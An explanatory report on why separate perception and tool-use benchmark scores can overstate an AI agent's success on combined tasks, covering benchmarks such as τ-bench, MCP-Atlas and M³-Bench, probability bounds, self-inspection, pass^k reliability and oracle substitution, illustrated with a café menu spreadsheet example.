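# Evaluating perception and tool use together: why separate benchmarks can overstate what AI agents can do

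## What perception, tool-use and computer-use benchmarks test

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that works on a task in steps. It calls software tools and reads what they return, and it continues until it stops on its own. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks test one ability at a time. In some, the model answers a question about a picture, while in others it receives a written request and a set of software tools. Office work, customer service and design often require both abilities in a single task, and several research groups now argue that the separate tests don't measure the combination. If they are right, good scores on both kinds of test can make an agent look more capable than it is.

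In a simple combined task, a café owner photographs the printed menu and asks an agent to put the dishes and prices into a spreadsheet. The agent first has to work out from the photograph which price belongs to which dish, and whether a smudged digit is a 3 or an 8. This is perception, extracting the facts that the task needs from an image, screen, audio or video. The agent then has to choose a tool that can write to spreadsheets, which may be only one or two of the dozens available. It also has to set the arguments, the values that it passes to the tool, such as the file name, the cell and the price. Once the file exists, the agent should open it as the owner will see it and compare it with the photograph. This is inspection, and the spreadsheet is the artifact, the file or other product that the agent makes or changes.

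Some mistakes at these stages are easier to detect than others. If the agent leaves out a required argument, it usually gets an error message and can try again. If it misreads 8.50 as 3.50, the spreadsheet program accepts the wrong price, and later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake unless the agent goes back to the photograph. Other faults appear only on the rendered page. When a column is too narrow, the file holds the right prices but the screen shows hash marks, so an agent that checks only the stored values will miss the problem.

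### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named piece of software with stated arguments. A program around the model runs the software and passes back the result. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this cycle as a short algorithm. In each round, the model writes a plan containing one or more tool calls, based on the task and everything returned so far, and the program executes them. Some tools return very long outputs, so a further step condenses the results before they reach the model. The program then adds the calls and condensed results to a running record, the trajectory. The cycle ends when the model signals that it has finished, or after 20 rounds, and the model writes its final answer from the trajectory. If the condensing step drops a detail, the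 agent has to call the tool again to get it back.

Most of the recent tests connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic proposed in 2024. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) explains that without such a standard, developers would have to write M × N adapters to connect M agents to N tools, each with its own format and error messages. Under MCP, whoever offers a set of tools runs a server that lists them and the arguments each one takes, and any agent that follows the standard can call them. This lets benchmark designers test an agent on software that people already use, whereas earlier designers often had to write imitations.

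A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the program that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) uses a harness built from a standard OpenAI toolkit, with added code to handle tool errors, overlong tool responses and growing conversation history. Choices like these can move a score by several points. In April 2026 Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard for a tool-use benchmark called MCP-Atlas, replaced its limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, added retries for temporary tool errors and upgraded the grading model. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate as 62.3% in text from before the change and 69.8% in the re-scored table. Because Scale Labs changed the grading and the harness together, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

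Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts partly completed tasks. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a benchmark of office tasks, reports both of the usual measures. Its pass rate is the fraction of tasks the agent completed in full (strict success), and its score is an average that includes partial credit (a partial score). The two can differ greatly. An agent that enters 19 of 20 menu prices correctly scores 95% if the grader counts prices and 0% if it counts finished menus. The café owner may care more about the second number, because finding the wrong price means checking all twenty.

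### Questions about a given image

In a typical perception benchmark, the model receives an image and a question about it and gives one answer, which the grader compares with a reference. For the menu, the question might be what the soup costs. *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, describes early tests of vision and language as ones in which the model responds from a fixed image and text, with no interaction. This format is easy to grade and isolates vision fairly well, since tool errors can't cause a wrong answer.

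Current models do fairly well on such tests but still miss many questions. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes results for Chartography, a chart-reading test that models take without tools. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, had scored 44.8%, so this ability is changing quickly. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive visual reasoning over images and video, Scale Labs lists a top score of 55.4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Since models still fail a quarter or more of the questions on these vision-only tests, part of any low score on a combined task may reflect weak vision rather than difficulty combining vision with tool use.

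*AgentVista* points out that the static format does not test whether an agent can choose actions, call tools and verify intermediate results. The format also leaves out a part of perception, which is deciding what to look for. A question such as "what does the soup cost?" specifies the fact to find. With the café owner's request, the agent has to work out that prices matter and the decorative border doesn't, that "market price" is not a number, and that a footnote about a surcharge may belong in the sheet. It also has to get every row right, while the benchmark question covers only one.

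### Tests of tool calls on text

The simplest tool-use tests check whether a model can write a correct call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known of these tests. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and it writes one or more calls. In the basic form of the test, the grader parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the function's name, its arguments and their values, and checks it against what the request requires. Because the grader doesn't run the calls, the method extends to thousands of functions. For the menu, a comparable item would ask the model to write 8.50 into cell B2 of a named file. The request already contains the price, so the model only has to put it in the right place.

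Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading models excelled at such single-turn calls, while memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances remained open problems. The benchmark has expanded to cover more of these areas. The Gorilla project's package page for its *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists a third version with conversations and multi-step tasks, and a fourth with web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Guo and colleagues nonetheless object to grading call by call, arguing that checking correctness against a fixed format does not adequately measure whether the agent completes the task. They point to user reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat GPT-4o on complex tool tasks, which did not match the two models' BFCL rankings. User reports are weak evidence for a general claim, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent can recover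 from a bad call, and a series of valid calls can produce the wrong result.

An alternative is to let the agent act and then check what changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) does this for customer service. A language model plays the customer, following a script the agent can't see. The agent talks with this simulated customer, consults a written policy, and uses tools that read from and write to a database of orders or flight bookings. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if it returns the water bottle, changes nothing else, and gives the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies.

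The grade is a product of two values, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The value r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and r_output is 1 if the replies contain the required information. The agent must score 1 on both to pass the task. The conversation can take any course, and the agent can look up anything along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might break the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass because the database ends up the same. Any test that grades only the end state has some version of this problem. Yao and colleagues also define pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

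Li and colleagues extended the approach to ordinary office software. Their benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks over 32 applications and 604 tools, and each task takes an agent about 20 turns on average. In one task the agent searches an inbox for homework, downloads the attached Python files, runs each one, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course-management system. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. Most tasks start with realistic clutter like this. Each task has its own grading script, which compares the final state of the applications with the correct one. In October 2025 the best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the figure mainly shows how hard long tasks were for agents that already wrote single calls well.

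MCP-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, has 104 tasks over 28 servers and 250 tools. Each task also gives the agent access to ten servers it doesn't need, which adds more than 100 irrelevant tools. The requests are deliberately vague about method. One is for a briefing on why a type of melanoma becomes resistant to treatment, with real paper identifiers and trial numbers, and the agent has to find out which databases hold them. A program checks whether each tool the agent called exists, whether the arguments had the required form, and whether the call ran without error. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) then scores task completion, choice of tools and planning. Li and colleagues prefer fixed rules to model judges because they consider rules more reliable and easier to reproduce, but such rules need a definite right answer, which a research briefing doesn't have.

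*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks over 36 servers and 220 tools. Its scoring is a compromise between partial credit and strict success. Task writers break the correct answer into separate factual claims, and a model judge marks each claim in the agent's answer as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). The agent passes the task if the average is at least 0.75, so it can pass a task with four claims by getting three right and one entirely wrong. One task asks for the abstract of a paper on online advertising, and then for the date and locality of the user's most engaging advertising campaign. An older model found the paper but not the campaign data. It earned credit for two of the five claims, so it failed with a score of 0.4.

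By October 2026 the best result on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 88.1%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, followed by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.2%. Their margins of error, about two points each way, overlap. People who say that agents are good with tools have scores like these in mind, but the scores depend on much more than tool calls. Bandi and colleagues ran an automated diagnosis of roughly 6,900 failures by 20 earlier models and attributed only 36.7% to the calls themselves, such as a wrong tool, malformed arguments or no call at all. In the other 63.3% the agent misunderstood the task, stopped too early, misread what a tool returned or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Among the stronger models, failures were shifting further away from the calls. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely stopped too early, but faulty synthesis of what they had gathered made up 19.8% and 25.0% of their failures,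 respectively. Abilities therefore already interact in a tool-use test without images, and a fair account of what images add has to allow for that.

For this report's question, the main gap in these tool-use benchmarks is the lack of images. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares existing benchmarks and marks Toolathlon, MCP-Atlas and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, as having no image or screen input. At least part of the reason is that text is easier to grade. Guo and colleagues kept 33 of 369 candidate MCP servers, requiring among other things that a server deal mainly in text, because they found anything else hard to grade quantitatively. MCP-Atlas also grades agents on their final written answer, so an agent could pass every task without producing a document that needs visual inspection.

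### Tests that join seeing and acting

Attempts to test images and tools together date back to at least 2024. *M&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 4,000 tasks that require several steps and several kinds of media, along with 33 tools, some of which are vision models and image-processing programs. It mainly studies planning, comparing models that write a whole plan at once with models that plan one step at a time, plans in code with plans in a structured data format, and different kinds of feedback on the plan. The language model planned and sent work to other models, so much of the visual perception happened inside the tools.

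GTA, also from 2024, tied images more closely to the agent's reasoning. *ReGRPO* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents that uses GTA as a test, reports that it has 229 tasks and 252 images. A task might involve reading a receipt or a chart and then using the numbers, usually in two to four tool steps and never more than eight. An early system built on GPT-4 answered 46.6% correctly. GTA is small by present standards. Ma, Feng and colleagues note that it has 14 tools and is stateless, meaning no call changes a lasting record such as a calendar or an order database. All the images arrive with the opening request.

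In computer-use tests, the agent looks at a screen and acts on it much as a person would, by clicking and typing. The most prominent is OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software, and scores on it are now high. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, against 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores include partial credit, so Fable 5.2 did not necessarily finish 89.3% of the tasks, and the scores are not comparable to pass rates from MCP-Atlas. A single score for a whole task also doesn't show where a failure began. An agent that misreads a menu label may leave the computer in the same state as one that reads it correctly but clicks in the wrong place.

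OSWorld tests perception and action together, because an agent must find the right button on the screen before it can press it. Ma, Feng and colleagues group it with benchmarks for agents that both perceive and act. M³-Bench also tests both, by combining images with calls to MCP tools. *TOBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of customer-service and creative tasks, states that existing benchmarks often evaluate tool use, computer use and multimodal reasoning "in isolation". That criticism is fair to Chartography and MCP-Atlas, but it is wrong about OSWorld and M³-Bench if "in isolation" means that a test separates perception from action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists OSWorld 2.0 under the heading "Multimodal", beside Chartography, and puts a version of Toolathlon in a different section with professional tasks, so a reader who skims the headings could mistake OSWorld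 for a vision test.

The main disagreement is over which stages of a task these combined tests leave ungraded. The most important of these is inspection, when the agent checks its own output. Suppose the agent fills in the menu spreadsheet on screen, and a script then compares the cells in the file with the correct prices. To pass, the agent must read the photograph and operate the software, so the grade covers both perception and action. The agent also gets a new view of the screen as it works, so it can notice mistakes. But the script would pass an agent that made no mistakes and never looked back at the sheet. It would also pass a sheet that displayed hash marks instead of prices, as long as the stored values were right. *TOBench* makes inspection part of the task by requiring the agent to look at the rendered or converted file and correct it where it falls short of the request.

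## Why separate scores do not determine success on a combined task

Suppose that an agent must get four things right to make the café owner's spreadsheet. It has to read the photograph, choose the right tool, set the arguments, and lay out the sheet so that every price shows. Suppose too that it gets each stage right on 90% of menus. One wrong stage is enough to spoil a sheet, so the agent won't finish 90% of them. Out of 100 menus, it reads 90 correctly. If it chooses the wrong tool on a tenth of those, 81 remain, and after a tenth of the remainder fail on arguments and another tenth on layout, about 66 are left:

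0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

This product rule holds if the stages fail independently, meaning that success at one stage does not change the chance of success at another. The four scores can't show whether the stages are independent, because each gives only the number of menus that fail at one stage, not which ones.

If the failures never overlap, the four stages spoil 10 different menus each, and 60 of the 100 sheets come out right. If all four stages fail on the same 10 menus, 90 come out right. The result can't fall below 60, because four stages with 10 failures each can spoil at most 40 menus, and it can't rise above 90, because misreading alone spoils 10. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For m stages with success rates p₁ to pₘ, they are:

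max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

Both limits are attainable, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out, so nobody can narrow the range without knowing something about how the failures overlap. The range is often too wide to be useful. If an agent succeeds at each of four stages 75% of the time, it might complete anywhere from none to three quarters of its tasks.

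The quantity that would settle the matter is a chain of conditional rates:

P(all four) = P(read) × P(tool, given read) × P(arguments, given read and tool) × P(layout, given all three)

This equation always holds, but it needs the agent's success rate on menus it has already read correctly, while a separate tool test gives the success rate over that test's own tasks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) works through a similar case, in which one study relates a model's benchmark score to the defects in its drafts and another measures how many defects reviewers remove. Combining the two results requires the reviewers' success rate on drafts from models with that score. If a strong model leaves mostly subtle defects, for example, the reviewers' average rate will overstate how many of them they remove. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, scores three stages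 separately and warns that its combined scores are not end-to-end success probabilities.

Even the Fréchet bounds assume that all the scores come from the same tasks, and separate benchmarks use different tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% on Chartography and 87.2% on MCP-Atlas, which gives a range of 32.0% to 44.8%. But a printed menu is probably easier to read than Chartography's charts, so the model could well score above 44.8% on the café owner's task. It could also score below 32.0% if the photograph were harder to read.

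### How the product rule fares on real agents

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the product rule on text-only tasks in which agents send requests to simulated web services. They built each subtask to work both alone and as part of a chain of up to 20, so they could predict an agent's success on a chain from its success on the parts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Across 19 models, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%, counting only chains that at least one model could pass. Wan and colleagues calculated the predictions separately for each model and each simulated world, so differences between easy and hard worlds don't explain the gap.

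They offer two explanations. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so an agent can pass without completing every part. Success is also correlated within a run, because a model that copes with the early parts of a world tends to cope with the later ones. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) provides a cleaner measurement using ALFWorld, a simulated household game with an exact record of whether each step was right. For both models tested, multiplying the separate step success rates again underestimated the actual success rate at every length beyond a few steps.

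Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that we should expect the true rate to exceed the product of the separate rates when success at one stage makes success at the others more likely. For two stages, the true rate equals the product plus the covariance, which measures how much the two successes go together, so the product rule often underestimates the true rate. The separate scores still overstated success on the combined task in Wan and colleagues' experiment, where the models passed 93% of single subtasks but 74% of the long chains. In a task that mixes vision and tools, the true rate could be closer to the product because the failures may overlap less. Reading a photograph has less in common with choosing a spreadsheet tool than twenty requests to web services have with each other.

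### Four ways to overstate an agent's ability

Accumulating errors are one reason separate scores can mislead, even when each score is accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which an agent that has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right has less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from mistakes and errors are rarely independent.

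An agent may also do worse at a stage within a long task than when that stage is tested alone. Reading is harder when no question names the fact to find, and earlier mistakes can lead to more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history. If reading drops from 90% to 70% in the café task while the other stages stay the same, the product falls from 0.656 to 0.51 and the lower bound from 0.60 to 0.40. The agent could then succeed less often than the lower bound calculated from its published scores.

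The separate tests may leave out a stage of the task. Neither a chart question nor a text-only tool test shows whether an agent looks at the file it has made. In one failure that *TOBench* describes, the agent produced a slide deck and stopped without viewing it, although parts of the layout overlapped. Multiplying only the scores for reading, tool choice and arguments gives 0.729 for the café task, which ignores the chance that the layout is wrong and the agent doesn't notice.

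Finally, a success on a tool-use benchmark may be attributed to a tool even if the model would have succeeded without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examines two models trained to use image tools, such as cropping and enlarging. Of the problems each model solved with tools, at least one setup without tools also solved 96.0% for Thyme and 93.2% for DeepEyesV2. These percentages somewhat exaggerate what a single run without tools would achieve, because they count a problem as solved if any of several setups solved it. They still suggest that a good score with tools is weak evidence that the tools helped. The distinction matters for the café owner because the agent can't produce a spreadsheet without operating the software, however well it reasons about the photograph.

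*Beacon* (2026) proposes separate measures for when tool use helps a model and when it harms it. The model first answers each problem several times without tools. A problem counts as hard if at most one answer is right and easy if at least four are. Tool-Gain is the share of all responses in which the model uses a tool and solves a hard problem. Tool-Harm is the share in which it uses a tool and fails an easy one. An ordinary accuracy score mixes these cases with the many problems on which the tool made no difference.

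### How inspection and tools can raise success

So far every added stage has been another chance to fail. Inspection works differently, because an agent that skips it does no damage to a correct sheet, and an agent that does it well can rescue a wrong one. Let p be the chance that the sheet is right before inspection, d the chance that the agent notices an error, r the chance that it then repairs it, and f the chance that it spoils a correct sheet. The success rate after inspection is:

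p′ = p + (1 − p) · d · r − p · f

The middle term adds the wrong sheets that the agent rescues, and the last one removes the right sheets that it ruins. Take the 0.656 from the product rule, and suppose that the agent notices half of its errors (d = 0.5), repairs 80% of those (r = 0.8) and spoils 2% of correct sheets (f = 0.02):

p′ = 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.656 × 0.02 = 0.656 + 0.138 − 0.013 ≈ 0.78

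An agent with mediocre inspection thus scores 12 points above the product. The benefit shrinks as the first draft improves, because the agent has fewer wrong sheets to fix and more correct ones it could damage. With these values, inspection stops helping once the agent gets about 95% of sheets right without it.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found this effect when asking 29 language models to reconsider their answers. Llama-3.1-8B started with 17.4% of a set of arithmetic problems right. On revision, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, gaining 25.5 points overall. On a reading test, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but it lost 1.1 points overall because it had started with about 89% right. These models received no new evidence before revising.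 An agent that opens its spreadsheet does, so it should be able to find some errors that rereading its answer would not reveal.

In practice, the size of d depends on the kind of error. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-use agent a separate checker, a model that reads the saved files without seeing the agent's account of its work. The checker rejected 8 of the 76 finished tasks whose final result was faulty and 1 of the 29 whose result was correct. The 76 exclude faults that the agent repaired after an earlier rejection, so the checker caught somewhat more than these figures suggest. The agent completed 26.9% of tasks with the checker and 23.1% without it, a difference of about four tasks in 108, which chance could easily produce.

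Most of the errors that got through were wrong values rather than missing or misplaced files. Yang and colleagues explain that a checker that interprets the same source in the same way reaches the same wrong answer. An agent that misread 8.50 as 3.50 in the photograph may well misread it again when it looks back. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two copies of one model on a task that one copy handed to the other. Both copies failed on 90.0% of the missions where either did. Correlated failures therefore raise a chain's success above the product of the separate scores, but they also make a second look by the same model less useful.

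*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated inspection by applying the repair formula again after each round. With the values above, success rises from 0.656 to 0.78, then 0.85 and 0.89, and levels off at about 0.95. This limit, d·r / (d·r + f), does not depend on the quality of the first draft. But the calculation assumes that the chance of fixing an error stays the same in every round. If the agent repeats the same misreading, later rounds add little.

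Tools can also compensate for weak visual perception. A vision score obtained without them may therefore understate what an agent can perceive with them, although the usual concern is that separate scores overstate ability. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares models that answered visual questions in one go with the same models inside agent programs such as Claude Code, where they could examine an image again. Across 388 tasks and several models, total failures fell from 944 to 759 with the agent programs, and errors of perception and missed cues fell by 19–37%. Enlarging a picture did not help the models judge depth, however, and they sometimes abandoned a correct first reading after further reasoning. *AgentVista* reports that leading agents can often zoom in on the right region and still misread it when the image is blurry or the detail is subtle.

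### Strict grading and repeated success

Part of the gap between separate and combined scores may come from whether the marking gives partial credit. Suppose a grader checks 27 requirements and an agent meets each with a probability of 95%, independently. Its average partial score is 95%, but it meets all 27 requirements in only 0.95²⁷, or 25%, of tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Yang and colleagues' agent averaged 61.6% with partial credit but completed only 26.9% of tasks, as mentioned above.

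Real requirements are rarely independent. If an agent saves the menu under the wrong file name, it may fail every check on the contents. For the same overall pass rate, concentrating failures in fewer tasks leaves more tasks fully correct. If each task has 27 checks and the agent passes 95% of all checks, its strict score (the share of tasks with every check passed) could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. A strict score on a combined test such as TOBench, which requires every criterion to pass, will therefore usually be lower than a partial score (the share of checks passed) on a separate test, whether or not the agent has trouble combining skills.

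A café that updates its menu every week also needs an agent that succeeds every time. τ-bench measures this consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task k times in a row, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ, its pass^k on that task is ρᵏ. The average depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest also averages 80%, but its pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴) / 2, or 0.56.

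For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calculates pass^k for each task before averaging, instead of raising the overall average to the power k. Testers don't know ρ and have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in N attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the attempts. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, this is 15/70, or 21%. The simpler calculation, (6/8)⁴, gives 32%. It tends to overestimate because it can count the same successful attempt more than once.

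Actual agents are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts at business tasks and had a pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task, of 46.89%. The paper uses the simpler calculation, so the pass^20 figure is probably somewhat high. But an agent with a 58.31% chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so GPT-6 Astra must succeed nearly every time on a large share of the tasks and fail often on the others. Similar differences in difficulty could also make the stages of a combined task succeed or fail together. For example, a sharp photograph of a short menu is easy to read and gives a sheet that is easy to lay out, so both stages tend to succeed.

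Models that look alike on an easier measure can also differ in reliability. Wan and colleagues gave 19 models five attempts at each task. Each model solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. If a vendor reports the best of several attempts on a separate test and a customer gets one attempt on a combined task, the customer will see a drop unrelated to vision or tools.

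### Finding the cause of a low combined score

Testers can locate a weakness through oracle substitution, which means giving the agent the right output for one stage and measuring how much its success rises. The idea is older than language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a captioning system that detected what was in an image, generated sentences and ranked them. The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the correction back into the system and observed how much the final captions improved. For the café task, a tester would give the agent a correct list of dishes and prices along with the photograph.

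The gain from perfect reading depends on how the failures overlap. With four independent stages at 90%, perfect reading raises success from 0.656 to 0.729. If each stage fails on different menus, success rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If all the stages fail on the same menus, success stays at 0.90, because the other three stages still fail on them. A small gain therefore doesn't show that an agent reads well. *SCOPER* (2026), a test of agents that act in simulated surroundings, also warns against using the gains from its oracle conditions to rank the importance of the underlying skills, because those conditions supply different amounts of information.

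Giving agents accurate perceptual information has improved their results by different amounts in different experiments. In *PRISM* (2026), an agent in a simulated environment completed 74.0% of tasks when it received a true list of the visible objects and 62.0% when a vision model supplied the list. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) replaced imperfect vision and audio tools with ones that returned the true positions of people and sounds, and the agent's accuracy in meeting the user's goal rose only from 47.1% to 51.1%. Organizing the evidence differently while keeping the imperfect tools helped more, raising accuracy to 54.1%.

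A tester must also make sure that the oracle replaces only one skill. *VibePrevisBench* (2026), which tests agents on building animated scenes, replaced a video with a caption written from the hidden reference facts about events, cuts and camera. The average score on five tasks rose by 15.6 points. With the caption, the agent did not have to watch the video, but it probably also learned which details mattered. *SCOPER* avoids the problem by describing every relevant state of every visible object without indicating which objects the task needs.

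Oracle substitution can show that a stage is weak, but it can't show whether the agent handles that stage worse because it must also use tools. Testing this requires a two-by-two design that varies the input and the tool demand separately. The invented figures below show how this would work for the menu.

| | Reply with a list of prices | Make the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Typed menu | 95% | 80% |
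| Photographed menu | 85% | ? |

When the agent only has to list the prices, using a photograph lowers its score by 10 points. If it makes 70% of the spreadsheets correctly from photographs, its spreadsheet score also drops by 10 points, and the combined task is harder only because it contains two difficulties. If it makes 55% correctly, the drop is 25 points, and the extra 15 are a combination effect. Longer tasks and stricter grading are less likely to produce this extra drop because they lower both figures in the spreadsheet column.

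The tester has to choose a scale in advance. Subtracting points predicts 70% for the empty cell, while multiplying (80% × 85/95) predicts about 72%. These predictions are close, but the two methods can differ widely when scores are low. If the scores were 90% for the typed list, 45% for the photographed list and 40% for the typed spreadsheet, subtraction would predict an impossible −5% and multiplication 20%.

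The typed menu must also contain everything on the printed one, including the "market price" and the footnote about a surcharge. Otherwise the typed version removes the work of deciding what matters as well as the work of seeing. *MMCL-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn rules and procedures from images, compares five versions of its input, ranging from the original images to pure text. It compares them only on tasks that can be put into words without changing their meaning. GPT-5.4 passed 75.0% of those tasks when it received both the teaching material and the test details as text, so it would probably still have failed about a quarter of them if it had perceived the images perfectly. These versions vary only the input, however, and a two-by-two design would also have to vary the tool demand.

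Such an experiment also needs many tasks, because it combines four uncertain percentages. With 100 different menus in each cell, the standard error of the combination effect in this example would be about 8 points, so a true effect of 15 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using the same 100 menus in all four cells would usually reduce the uncertainty, as long as the agent keeps no memory between attempts.

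## Comparing tool calls with a reference solution: M³-Bench

A cheaper way to look for an agent's weak stage is to read the record of what it did. If a tester has a correct list of tool calls for a task, a program can compare the agent's calls with that list and show which ones are missing, unnecessary or different. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, apply this method to tasks that begin with an image. Their benchmark has 28 tasks in several variants, for a total of 208 reference solutions, and draws on 231 tools from 28 MCP servers. (*TOBench* lists slightly different totals, 211 tasks and 232 tools.)

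In one task, the agent sees a photograph of a shop shelf, identifies the products and looks up their prices on Amazon. In another, it marks the hazards in a photograph of a building site and puts the result into a slide deck. The tools also do some of the image processing. For example, the agent can identify a book from its barcode by calling a scanner that returns the number, so that task demands much less of the agent's own vision than the shop shelf task does.

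Reference solutions average 3.1 steps and 6.4 tool calls. Calls in the same step don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Later steps use the results of earlier ones.

### Building the reference solutions

A person writes the instruction for each image and decides which tools are allowed. A model, the executor, works through the task in steps until it decides the task is complete. A second model, the judge, reads the whole record and is instructed to reject the run if dependent calls came in the wrong order or if the executor continued despite clearly wrong information from a tool. If the run passes, the judge deletes failed and unnecessary calls and merges calls that could have run together. Human checkers then review the result.

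Zhou and colleagues tested this process by having 30 researchers each compare 20 raw runs with their cleaned-up versions, without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the cleaned-up version in 589 of 600 comparisons, which is good evidence that the cleaning improves a run. But they didn't compare two clean solutions that took different routes, so the study doesn't show that an agent should follow the reference route rather than another.

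### Matching the calls

The grader can't insist on identical calls, because two agents may search for the same product in slightly different words. It therefore turns each call into a line of text containing the tool's name and the arguments. A sentence encoder, a model that represents text as a vector, converts each line so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two calls x and y is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

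S = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The program compares calls only if they use the same tool. It then pairs them one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, S. It discards any pair with a similarity below 0.6. This matching ignores the step in which a call occurs, so an agent that later corrects a wrong call still receives credit.

Suppose the café owner photographs a shelf of supplies and asks for a spreadsheet of current prices. The agent misreads one label.

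| Tool | Reference call | Agent's call |
|---|---|---|
| Product search | Heinz ketchup 570 g | Heinz ketchup 570 g |
| Product search | Colman's mustard 100 g | Colman's custard 100 g |
| Write to spreadsheet | Ketchup and mustard prices | Ketchup and "custard" prices |

The ketchup searches are identical, so their similarity is 1.00. Suppose the two spreadsheet calls have a similarity of 0.92. The scores then depend on the similarity the encoder assigns to the mustard and custard searches. Recall is the share of reference calls that have a match, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that have one. Argument similarity is the average similarity of the strong matches, those with a similarity of at least 0.8.

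| Similarity of the misread search | Recall | Precision | Argument similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0.96 |
| 0.52 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.96 |

With a similarity of 0.84, the agent gets full recall even though it looked up the wrong product. With 0.52, it gets the same recall and precision as an agent that forgot the mustard and ran an unrelated search. Because the average leaves out the bad call, argument similarity is highest in the two rows where the encoder gives that call a lower similarity score.

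Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 by asking study participants to sort 40 pairs of calls by how closely they corresponded. Forty pairs is a small sample for 231 tools, and wrong numbers may be harder for an encoder to detect than wrong names. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on finding text by its numerical details, and their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 encoders, the similarity of two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. Neither paper tested the matching in M³-Bench, but a call with a price of 3.50 could plausibly match a reference call with a price of 8.50.

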